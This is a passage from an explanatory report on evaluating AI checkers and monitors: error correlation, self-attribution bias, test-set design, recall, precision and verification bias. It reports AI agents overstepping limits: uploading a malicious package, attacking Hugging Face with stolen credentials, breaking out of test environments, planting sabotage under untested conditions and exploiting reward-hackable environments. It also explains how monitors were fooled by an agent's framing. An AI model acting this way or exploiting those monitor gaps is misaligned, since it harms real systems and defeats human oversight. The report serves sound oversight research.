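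Chen proves that with three or more checkers, the correlation between every pair is not enough to predict how many errors they all miss. Suppose there are 100 errors, each of three checkers misses 20, and every pair misses 12 in common. The number missed by all three could be anywhere from 4 to 12, so the team has to count the errors that all the checkers miss.

Kohli's judges voted, so a mistaken majority could overrule the best judge. A pipeline that acts on any single flag avoids this but raises more false alarms.

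### Whether family or accuracy matters more

Two studies reach different conclusions about how much it helps to use a checker from another model family. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. They compared pairs of models using probes, which are simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

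This is because correlation affects only the second term in the formula for joint misses. That term made up about half of the shared errors, so a modest drop in correlation reduced shared error by only about one percentage point. Individual pairs differed much more, with shared error ranging from 0.5% to 29%. On average, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

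*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for checkers from a different model family. The study tested 37 open models on nine sets of tasks and measured how much more often the solutions a checker accepted were correct than the producer's solutions overall. The improvement was smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families.

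One likely reason is that recent models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models. A model that missed an error in its first check has a good chance of missing it again.

The different setups probably explain much of the disagreement. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, neither model had written the claims, whereas Lu and colleagues' checkers read a full solution, which a related model may accept because it would have reasoned the same way. Lu and colleagues' setup is closer to a working pipeline, so the case for an outside checker is somewhat stronger than the probe results suggest. But they tested models of at most 72 billion parameters, well behind today's best.

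### When a model checks its own work

Another problem with using the producer as its own checker is that its ratings can depend on how the system presents the output. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or later in the conversation where the model had produced them. Models rated the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn.

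When models rated their own code in a new conversation, their ratings separated correct from incorrect patches almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.92 when the request for a rating came in the turn right after the code, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. In one test of insecure code, the bias made approval five times as likely. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and letting it reason more did not reliably help.

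The bias was much weaker, or absent, when the action presented as the checker's own really came from another model or a person. A team that tests its checker on stock examples could therefore miss the problem. To avoid the bias, the team should open a new conversation for the check and supply the output as material to review.

A model keeps its other preferences and gaps in knowledge when it starts a new conversation. *Three Ceilings* cites work by Pombal and colleagues which found that *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over other models', can persist even when the judge follows an objective checklist. Adding more judges reduced this preference but did not remove it.

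### When the producer's reasoning persuades the checker

A checker can also go wrong by accepting the producer's explanation of what it is doing. Anthropic's newer offline monitors would have missed the break-in mentioned earlier for this reason. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its environment as a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the transcript, the monitors accepted that description and concluded that no real harm was taking place. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and the company's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably.

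Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier conversation. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. The model evidently read the evidence better without the interpretation that had built up in that conversation, and the same may be true of a checker.

METR had a similar problem when it investigated an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one analysis that failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The conduct involved stolen credentials, according to Albergotti's *Humans can't fight AI with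 AI* (2026). A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". "The board" was the unauthorised message board where the agents had planned the attack.

METR saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying. But it warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used for analysis, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent under review (quoted in Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model. It is unknown whether another company's model would have been more critical. Hall and Thompson, who are testing AI auditors themselves, treat it as an open question whether one company's models can reliably audit each other.

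*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in a controlled experiment. Five AI overseers judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others came with a description of the checks supposedly behind them. When the recommendation was wrong, the most detailed description included a false statement that the broken requirement had been verified. Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But when they could not see which restaurant each customer review described, they rejected 39% of the correct recommendations that had no explanation and 60% of those with a detailed one.

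The rise in false alarms was mostly in three open models. One of them, from the Qwen family, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, and was almost as confident when wrong as when right. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant beside each review greatly reduced false alarms, but in the three open models they still increased as the explanations became more detailed.

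These results are compatible with the incidents. In the experiment, the error broke a single clear rule, and the review that exposed it was always in a short list shown to the overseer, who could check the explanation against that evidence and find the conflict. In the incidents, the checker had to interpret many clues scattered over a long transcript, and the producer's reasoning supplied a ready-made interpretation. The experiment used no hidden errors, so it can't rule out that explanations conceal them.

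A team can test for both effects by running its checker on the same outputs with and without the producer's reasoning, then comparing misses and false alarms. Removing the reasoning permanently would be risky because it sometimes contains the only evidence of what the producer was trying to do. It is safer to have one checker read only the actions and tool results, have another read the full transcript, and send the case to a person if either flags it. Running two checkers costs more and will raise more false alarms.

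### Comparing the options

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Cheap, and has the full context | Rates its own actions too favourably |
| Same model, new conversation | Avoids most of that bias | Keeps the producer's gaps in knowledge |
| Stronger model from the same provider | Should miss fewer difficult errors | May approve its relatives' mistakes |
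| Older model | Cheap, and its errors may overlap less | Misses more overall, and may flag correct work it cannot follow |
| Similar model from another provider | Usually shares somewhat fewer errors | Considerable overlap remains |
| Non-AI check | Does not depend on a model's judgement | Covers only what someone can specify |
| Several checkers | An error has to pass all of them | More false alarms, and shared blind spots remain |

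The argument for using the strongest available checker is that a model cannot reliably flag errors it doesn't understand. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answer differed. Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy did more than model family to reduce shared errors, and Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the panel. However, a company needs reliable labels to find out which judge is best.

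A checker that is good at catching others' errors may not be as good at catching the producer's, which is the reason to use a different model. In Lu and colleagues' study, the strongest models were the most lenient when checking their own work. A different model can therefore be the better choice even if it is slightly weaker, particularly as a second checker.

How much weaker the second checker can be depends on how strongly its misses correlate with the first checker's. Suppose the first checker misses 20% of errors. If a strong second checker misses 15%, with a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 10.1% of errors. If an older model misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.1, the joint miss rate would be 10.0%. But if the older model's correlation were 0.3, which is nearer to what these studies found between model families, the joint rate would be 13.9%. Choosing a weak model for the sake of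 variety is therefore likely to let more errors through than choosing a strong one, unless the team has measured the correlation and found it to be low.

A sensible default is the most capable model from outside the producer's family, working in a new conversation. If every outside model is much weaker, a stronger model from the same family will probably catch more. Non-AI checks are the most promising addition wherever the task allows them. Software can recalculate an order's total from the cart, run a program's tests or confirm that a cited document exists, and a plausible explanation doesn't affect the result. Tests aren't independent if the producer also writes them, since it can build the same misunderstanding into the program and its tests.

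### Measuring joint misses on one's own data

Published error correlations vary too much between model pairs and tasks for a team to choose a checker from them alone. The team needs to test candidate checkers on real errors from its own producer, labeled by humans. If another AI model supplies the labels, any error that both it and a checker miss will count as correct work, and the results won't show the miss. The errors should also be found independently of the candidates, for example by people reading random samples, because a set built from one checker's past flags would make that checker look nearly perfect.

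The team then runs every candidate on the full set, with the inputs it would receive in use. It also runs them on correct outputs and adjusts their thresholds until they raise similar numbers of false alarms, because a checker that flags more of everything will naturally miss less. With 200 errors, the results for two checkers might be:

| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 144 | 16 | 160 |
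| A misses | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The joint miss rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%, three times the 4% expected if the checkers missed errors independently. The correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. For a company that already uses A, the most useful figure is the share of A's misses that B catches, which is 16 out of 40, or 40%. That estimate is based on only 40 errors, so its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 55%. Even if no error in the set had escaped both checkers, the true joint miss rate could be as high as 1.5%.

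Repeating the runs helps separate bad luck from shared blind spots. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* collects five answers to every question from each model and compares all 25 pairings of one model's answers with another's. The same method applied to two checkers would show whether an error escapes both in nearly every pairing or only in a few. The errors that nearly always escape are worth studying because they show what a third checker or a non-AI check would have to catch.

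Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no labels. They write pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask both checkers about each claim separately. If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for their shared errors.

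The test misses cases in which both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those answers are consistent. In the researchers' example, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs but contradict themselves in only 6 of those, so the test finds 6 of the 10 shared errors. A high rate of contradictions is a good reason to reject a pair of checkers, but a rate of zero is only weak evidence that they make different mistakes.

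## Testing the checker before use, and what the tests leave untested

Before a checker goes live, a team can estimate its recall by running it on outputs that contain known errors and counting how many it flags. The accuracy of this estimate in use depends on whether the test errors resemble the ones the producer will make.

### Building the test set

*Natural* errors are the most realistic because the producer made them in real use. But those that people find through complaints, incidents or audits are likely to be the more obvious ones. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, and GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Collecting errors from a random sample of outputs avoids this problem but takes many hours of reading.

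To *plant* an error, someone takes a correct output and puts a fault into it, for example by changing a drug dose or deleting an allergy. The team then knows what is wrong, can choose the type of error, and has a correct version for comparison. But planted errors tend to be tidier than natural ones, with a single fault in an otherwise good output.

A team can generate examples of rare behaviour by setting up situations that produce it. METR built a prototype evaluation called SHUSHCAST, in which agents carry out side tasks and monitors have to catch them. Anthropic generated some of its test cases by instructing a model to act out a misaligned persona. This method covers only the situations that someone thought of.

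The team should run these errors through the whole pipeline, up to the reviewer's queue, not just the checker model. It should also include correct outputs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on AI-written medical notes. When they told one checker to look for missing information as well as unsupported statements, the share of notes with a missing fact that it flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3%. But the share of correct notes it flagged also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%, so the checker had mostly become more likely to flag any note. A test without correct notes would have shown only the fourfold rise in recall.

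A team should leave part of the set unused until the end, because if it keeps adjusting a prompt until the score is good, that score will be partly luck. Fox and colleagues had a program rewrite a checker's prompt and keep the versions that scored best on 20 consultations. The winning version scored 5.2 points above the original prompt on those consultations, but 2.3 points below it on 47 others that the program had not used.

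The team also has to decide what counts as one error. An agent's transcript can contain dozens of harmful steps, and a single flag may expose them all. In Anthropic's April tests, the output-only checker flagged 72% of single generated outputs, but 96% of whole conversations from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of covert sabotage. The two sets differ in other ways, but a long conversation gives a checker more chances to flag something. If each of a producer's errors is confined to a single output, the figure for conversations will overstate the share of errors the checker catches.

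The team should report recall for each type of error, along with the number of cases tested. If a checker catches all 20 errors of one type, its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 14%. If it catches 60 out of 60, the limit is 5%. These limits assume independent cases, and 20 variations on the same mistake provide much less evidence than 20 different mistakes.

### How the mix of errors changes recall

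Overall recall is the recall for each error type, weighted by that type's share of all errors:

overall recall = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

where *w* is a type's share of the errors and *r* is the checker's recall on that type. The weights in a test come from whoever built it, while the weights in use come from the producer and its users. Suppose a team tests equal numbers of type A and type B errors, but the producer also makes errors of a type C that nobody thought to test:

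| Error type | Recall | Share of errors in the test | Share of errors in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| **Overall recall** | | **92.5%** | **68%** |

Recall in the test is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 90% = 92.5%. Recall in use is 0.4 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 68%. In a month with 4,000 errors, the team would expect the checker to miss 300, but it would miss 1,280, of which 1,080 would be type C.

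Adding more A and B errors to the test would not reveal the problem. Increasing the number of test errors from 400 to 40,000 would narrow the 95% interval from about 90–95% to 92.2–92.8%, but the estimate would still be for a mix of errors that does not occur in use.

If the team suspected that 30% of its errors were of an untested type, C, it could still calculate limits on overall recall. Types A and B contribute 65 percentage points, and type C can add anything from 0 to 30, so overall recall must lie between 65% and 95%. The width of that range equals the untested share. The mix of A and B hardly matters here, because any combination of the two gives a recall between 90% and 95%. The lowest recall for any tested type is therefore safer to rely on than the average, although it still doesn't cover type C.

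Recall can vary this much between test sets for a real checker. In April, Anthropic's prompt-and-output checker produced these results:

| Test cases | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Generated transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks | 5 of 7 |
| The most effective type of attack devised by a METR tester | About 0% |

An average of these results would depend almost entirely on how many cases of each kind Anthropic included. An earlier version of the checker had flagged 92% of the generated transcripts and 6 of the 7 real ones. The newer version did better on the generated transcripts but flagged only 5 of the real ones. A team with only the generated cases would have seen only the improvement. Still, a difference of one transcript is too small to show a real decline, and the 95% interval for 5 out of 7 runs from 36%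 to 92%.

### Errors that leave nothing to point at

Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes shows how a common type of error can end up as type C. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, between 54% and 86% of all errors in these notes were omissions, which are facts from the consultation that the note leaves out. The usual automated check is an AI model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

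To test such checkers, the researchers needed notes with exactly one known fault. They used AI models to list the facts in each transcript and repair the note to match, then deleted, changed or added one fact. The repair was needed because they could not assume that notes written by clinicians were correct. When they compared 98 of these, from two public collections, with the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages for the two collections were about 11 and 7.

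Deleting a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by other models. In most of the rest, the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The final set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 correct notes.

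Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a checker, which differed in what they looked for, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times. The first measure was how often a checker rated a flawed note below its correct version, where 0.5 is chance. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

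A working pipeline has no correct version to compare with, so a more practical measure is how often the checker flags a note when it sees only that note. Among the versions of the checker that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Running the checker eight times instead of once barely helped, as one would expect with a blind spot.

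The researchers' explanation is that an added statement gives the checker text to compare with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no text to examine. A checker could address this by first listing the facts in the transcript, then looking for each one in the note. The researchers tested two checkers that work this way. One uses several steps and flags a note if a critical fact is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones. The other follows the same procedure within a single prompt, and flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the correct ones. Both are clear improvements, but even the one that caught more omissions missed over six in ten.

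Some of the weakness is specific to the checkers in the study. All eight versions used the same GPT model, with reasoning turned off to save money. In one comparison, letting it reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model that always reasons flagged about 20% of omissions and 1% to 4% of correct notes. A company using a strong reasoning model should therefore get better results than the eight versions did. But both models were still much better at spotting added or altered statements than omissions, and extra reasoning widened the gap.

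A team that plants errors by hand could easily overlook a checker's weakness at catching omissions. Changing a number or inserting a false sentence takes seconds, but attempts to remove a fact completely often fail. If the team plants whichever errors are easiest to create, the test set will contain mostly the kinds that checkers catch best.

Having "omission" as a category in the test isn't enough either, because recall varied greatly within it. These are the results for the single-prompt checker:

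| What remained of the deleted fact | Notes | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 80 | 53% |
| A fragment | 86 | 24 | 28% |
| A full restatement elsewhere in the note | 57 | 4 | 7% |
| **All omissions** | **293** | **108** | **37%** |

The 37% is an average weighted by how many notes of each kind the researchers built. With only complete deletions, the same checker would have scored 53%. Deleting a statement is less serious when the note restates the fact elsewhere, because a reader can still find it. But in 55 of the 61 restatement cases in the full collection, the restatement was under a different heading from the deleted statement, so a doctor who looks for an allergy in the allergy section might not see it.

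### From constructed errors to real ones

Even a test that covers the right types of error may give a misleading score. Fox and colleagues compared their added and altered statements with MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts whose errors physicians had labelled. The best of the eight checkers scored 0.94 on the constructed errors and 0.83 on MEDEC. Part of the drop may be because MEDEC has no transcripts, so the checker had to judge the texts without a source.

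A more direct test used 261 notes from three commercial AI scribes. In 87 of them, a panel had confirmed an omission during an earlier audit. The panel had found no errors in the other 174. The researchers ran the two fact-listing checkers on these notes without changing their thresholds:

| Checker | Omissions flagged, constructed notes | False alarms, constructed notes | Omissions flagged, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
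|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of several steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The false alarm columns show the share of correct notes that the checker flagged. Recall more than doubled in practice, but the single-prompt checker also raised far more false alarms. Reviewers who had planned for 62 false alarms per 1,000 correct notes would get 442. A team that looked only at recall would miss this and think the checkers worked better in practice than in the test.

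Both changes occur because a constructed note lacks only the one deleted fact, while real notes leave out many small things. The several-step pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each real note and 1.1 from each constructed one. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be real omissions that the panel did not count. In the earlier audit, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 28% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the standard was.

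With a new threshold chosen on the real notes, the single-prompt checker flagged 32.2% of the omissions and 5.2% of the correct notes. It still beat the best of the original eight, which flagged 29.9% and 9.8% at its existing threshold. So the constructed notes were a reasonable guide to which checker was better, but a poor one for setting the threshold. A team needs labelled outputs from its own producer to set the threshold.

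### Conditions that no test included

A test can also miss an error that occurs only in circumstances the test never creates. Anthropic found an example when it tested its alignment audit, the investigation it carries out before releasing a model. Staff trained a model to misbehave and gave it to the audit as a kind of planted error. The model put bugs and flaws into code, but only under conditions that the audit did not include, and the audit did not detect it. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behaviour, and its training checks flagged the data used to train the model.

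Earlier exercises of this kind had gone well. In one, a person working with an AI auditor identified all three sabotaging models and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. Those results were correct for the models tested, but they could not show how the audit would do on a model whose bad behaviour it never triggered.

Anthropic believes a model with the same flaw would currently do no harm, because the conditions that trigger it do not arise in the company's own use. They could arise if, for example, staff adopted a new tool. In the formula, type C has a weight of zero today, but a change to the product could raise it even if the producer and the checker stayed the same. A team should therefore review its list of error types whenever it gives the producer new tools or new kinds of task, as well as when it replaces a model.

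The second example did cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the cases in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. In these exercises, a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, so the models saw evidence both that they were in a simulation and that they were on the real internet. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested such mixed signals together with a task that could not be solved within its permitted scope. It had seen milder forms of the behaviour before, but its testing had not shown that the problem could be this severe.

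The company has since simulated these conditions. In a version of the security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In separate tasks that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

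These rates may not carry over to real settings, because the test was a simulation. It was meant to measure how models behave when they mistake the real world for a simulation, but in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Anthropic also notes that the AI auditor running the scenarios tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably pushes the rates up.

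The incidents also let Anthropic test its checkers on errors that had occurred naturally. The offline monitor that accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation flagged only about 1% of the actions in that incident, but about half of those in Opus 4.7's attack. Three incidents are far too few to estimate recall, but they did expose this weakness.

Anthropic is extending its tests to runs with thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents. It says that building tests that are representative of behaviour in use is an open research problem, and it expects that other gaps remain.

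### What companies should report about their tests

Outsiders usually have only the developer's published figures to judge a pipeline by. GovAI examined what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their offline monitoring of internal agents, and knew of no other company that had published such information. It concluded that outsiders cannot work out how effective the monitoring is overall. One reason is that Anthropic's main figures cover only the checker, not the filter that follows it. Anthropic also tested the filter, but with five planted transcripts, which are too few to show how effective the filter is.

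GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what share of outputs the monitor reads, for each type of deployment;
2. report what share of planted attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what share of the attacks sent to review the reviewers then escalate;
4. report how much time passes between an attack and its detection;
5. make the planted attacks similar to the real ones they stand for, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

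An outsider could multiply the first three figures to estimate overall recall, if real attacks are equally common in the outputs the monitor reads and the ones it doesn't. Coverage figures for each type of deployment make it easier to judge whether they are. OpenAI, for example, leaves less than 0.1% of its traffic unmonitored, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, but that traffic comes mainly from custom and local setups, where agents may behave differently.

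A recall figure can count an error as caught no matter how late the flag comes, so time to detection also matters. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Representative Casar notes that, by the company's own account, the earliest break-in then known took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Staff found the January incident in August, about seven months after it happened. Anthropic's offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations at the time, so these delays show how long an error can stay hidden in unchecked transcripts, not how quickly the monitor works. A company could account for delay by reporting recall within a fixed period, such as the share of planted errors that reach a reviewer within a day.

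GovAI's fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow, because a company may have no real attacks to compare its planted ones with. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI had seen scheming, sabotage and deliberate underperformance only in synthetic tests. OpenAI built that monitor on an older model than the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, so the finding may be out of date. Even so, a company has no real cases to compare with for any serious error that has not happened yet.

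### Measuring recall on errors that have not happened

A defender of planted errors can reply that no other method can measure a checker's recall on events such as sabotage. If no real case has occurred, recall can't be calculated from real traffic. Waiting for enough real cases to measure it would mean accepting the harm they cause.

This is a good argument for planting errors, but the resulting number doesn't estimate recall on real cases. A checker that flags 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage has 95% recall on the kinds of sabotage the test writers imagined. If real sabotage looks different, recall could be much higher or lower, and testing another 1,000 cases by the same writers would not help.

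The claim that no real cases of sabotage have occurred also deserves some caution, because it often relies on the same monitor. If the monitor can't detect one form of sabotage, it will find no cases of it, and the company will conclude that this form occurs only in tests.

Planted errors provide much stronger evidence when the checker misses them than when it catches them. If it passes a realistic act of sabotage, the team has found a weakness it can work on, however often such acts occur. A catch shows only that the checker can recognise that particular version, so it is worth having people outside the team write some of the cases. A METR staff member who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's offline monitoring found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, though none was as severe as those it already knew about.

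For types of error that do occur in real work, a team can also compare how often the checker catches planted errors and real ones. If it catches 95% of planted billing mistakes but only 75% of real ones, sabotage cases planted by the same people probably also make the checker look better than it is. The gap may not be the same size for sabotage, so subtracting 20 points from the sabotage score would be falsely precise. It is better to publish a count, such as "46 of 50 planted cases flagged", and state who wrote the cases, which situations they cover and whether any real case exists for comparison.

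## What reviewing flagged cases can and cannot show

By reviewing a live checker's flags, people can find errors that the producer really made, which no constructed test can reveal. Staff can then correct a wrong answer, undo an agent's action or withdraw a faulty release. In the month described earlier, reviewers found 2,000 real errors from 10,000 flags, which was useful regardless of the checker's recall.

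A team can also estimate precision without reading every flag. If reviewers read a random 400 of the 10,000 flags and confirm 80, estimated precision is 20%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 24%. Sorting the false alarms by cause shows which ones the team could prevent. If 3,000 of the 8,000 false alarms come from the checker misreading the same refund policy, adding one line to its instructions might remove most of those 3,000.

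Reviewing flagged outputs also provides a little evidence about missed errors. Suppose the threshold is 80 and reviewers confirm 15% of the flags that score 80 to 82. Outputs that score 77 to 79 probably contain errors at a similar or slightly lower rate, so a team with time to spare could lower the threshold. This reasoning works only close to the threshold. An error in a blind spot may score 5, and reviewing flagged outputs can't show how many such errors there are.

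Precision also depends on how the team counts flags that nobody can settle. In a batch of 160 ordering-agent conversations, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. A second stage of review, which tried to refute each one, confirmed 85, refuted 22 and left 40 undecided. The first stage's precision was 58% if the undecided flags are counted as false alarms, 85% if they are counted as real problems, and 79% if they are left out.

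### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a flag, as they did with some of the training environments that Anthropic described in August 2026. By that spring, the company was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed or why, but a heavy workload may have contributed.

In April, the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could win by cheating. It returned the flagged environments to use only after fixing them.

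Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to see how much harm such faults could do. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a higher score. The company's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations, but Anthropic suspects that gaps in its quality control may still have contributed to its real incidents.

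A team can look for wrong dismissals by giving a sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict. If the second reviewer reads 200 of the 8,000 dismissed flags and finds 12 real errors, the full set probably contains about 480, with a 95% interval from 280 to 820. The checker's true precision would then be about 25% instead of 20%. At two minutes a flag, the second review takes less than seven hours. It is worth doing before the team uses the dismissed flags to tune the checker, which may otherwise learn to pass real errors.

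### When precision rises and recall falls

Reviewers who spend most of their time on false alarms will want fewer of them, and the simplest way to achieve that is to raise the threshold. Suppose the company raises it from 80 to 90, and the month's 4,000 errors stay the same:

| | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Confirmed errors | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Precision | 20% | 35% |
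| Misses | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Recall | 50% | 35% |

The workload falls by 60% and precision nearly doubles, but the checker misses 600 more errors. The number of confirmed errors also falls, which the team could mistake for an improvement in the producer.

The team can calculate this loss before raising the threshold, because reviewers have already judged every output that scored above 80. Of the 2,000 confirmed errors, 1,400 scored at least 90, so the new threshold will keep 70% of the old recall, whatever the old recall was.

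Precision can also rise when the checker hasn't changed. If the producer's error rate doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%, a checker with the same recall and false-alarm rate will flag about 4,000 real errors and 7,970 correct outputs. Precision will rise from 20% to 33% in a month when the producer made twice as many errors. A team that reports precision should therefore also report the number of confirmed errors and any change to the threshold or filter.

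### Why recall looks high when people check only the flags

Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests. Patients who test positive often go on to a biopsy or another definitive examination, while most who test negative do not. If researchers count only the patients who had the definitive examination, they include most of the disease the test found but little of what it missed, so the test's recall looks too high. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this distortion, known as *verification bias*, in 1983.

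Suppose the company's reviewers read all 10,000 flagged outputs and find 2,000 errors, then read 100 unflagged outputs that customers complained about and find 50 more. Among the reviewed outputs, the checker caught 2,000 of 2,050 errors, an apparent recall of 98%. If it actually missed 2,000 errors, its true recall is 50%. Had reviewers read only the flagged outputs, apparent recall would have been 100%, because the checker would have flagged every error they found.

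*Specificity*, the share of correct outputs that the checker leaves unflagged, is instead underestimated. Of the 8,050 correct outputs that reviewers found, the checker had left only 50 unflagged, so its apparent specificity is 0.6%, compared with 99.2% across the whole month.

Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction, which applies the error rate among the examined cases in each group, flagged and unflagged, to the whole group. This works only if the choice of which cases to examine depends on the test result and other recorded facts, not on whether something is really wrong. Complaints violate that condition because customers are more likely to complain about an output that is wrong. Half of the 100 complaints were justified, and applying that rate to all 990,000 unflagged outputs would give an absurd estimate of 495,000 errors. A random sample of the unflagged outputs would meet the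 condition.

### How a checker can be trained into its blind spot

Verification bias is more harmful when the company uses the same records to tune or train the checker. The records contain human verdicts on flagged outputs but almost none on the rest, so a team may be tempted to label every unflagged output as correct.

In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described this kind of gap as the *selective labels problem*. Their main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant offends while awaiting trial only if the judge releases them, so the records contain no outcome for anyone the judge jailed. Similarly, a company normally learns whether an output in its pipeline was wrong only if the checker flagged it.

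Suppose that in 1,000 of the month's 4,000 errors, the producer ignored an allergy the customer mentioned. The checker flags 100 of these, and the other 900 enter the training data labeled "correct". A checker trained on this data will estimate that such an output has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is far too low for a flag. It may then pass even the kind of case it used to catch, in which case the next month's data will contain all 1,000 such errors labeled "correct".

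The same labels make a better checker look worse. If a new checker flags the same 10,000 outputs as the old one, plus the 2,000 errors the old one missed, its true precision is 4,000 out of 12,000, or 33%. But those 2,000 extra catches count as false alarms under these labels, so its measured precision is 17%, compared with 20% for the old checker, and the team would probably reject it.

The ordering agent's pipeline had a similar loop in its regression tests, which show whether old faults have come back. Zhang and colleagues explain that the pipeline logs each case the judge fails and turns it into a test if the problem recurs. Of the 74 entries in the log, 43 concerned brand voice, 28 intent and 3 personalisation. None came under safeguards or order tracking, because the judge had no such categories, so a developer who relied on the log would have spent much of their time on the agent's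 tone. When people reviewed the 160 conversations mentioned above, they found 14 more recurring problems. Several were old faults that had returned after a fix, and the automated gate again did not report them as failures.

The simplest safeguard is to label an unflagged output "unknown" until a person has judged it. Lakkaraju and colleagues also found a way to learn more from incomplete records. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would jail, so their records contain outcomes that the stricter judges' records lack. A company can create similar records by running the checker at a much lower threshold for a day and having people read everything it flags. Their verdicts would allow a fair comparison of all higher thresholds, but wouldn't cover a blind spot whose errors score below even the lowered threshold.

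### Correcting a flag rate

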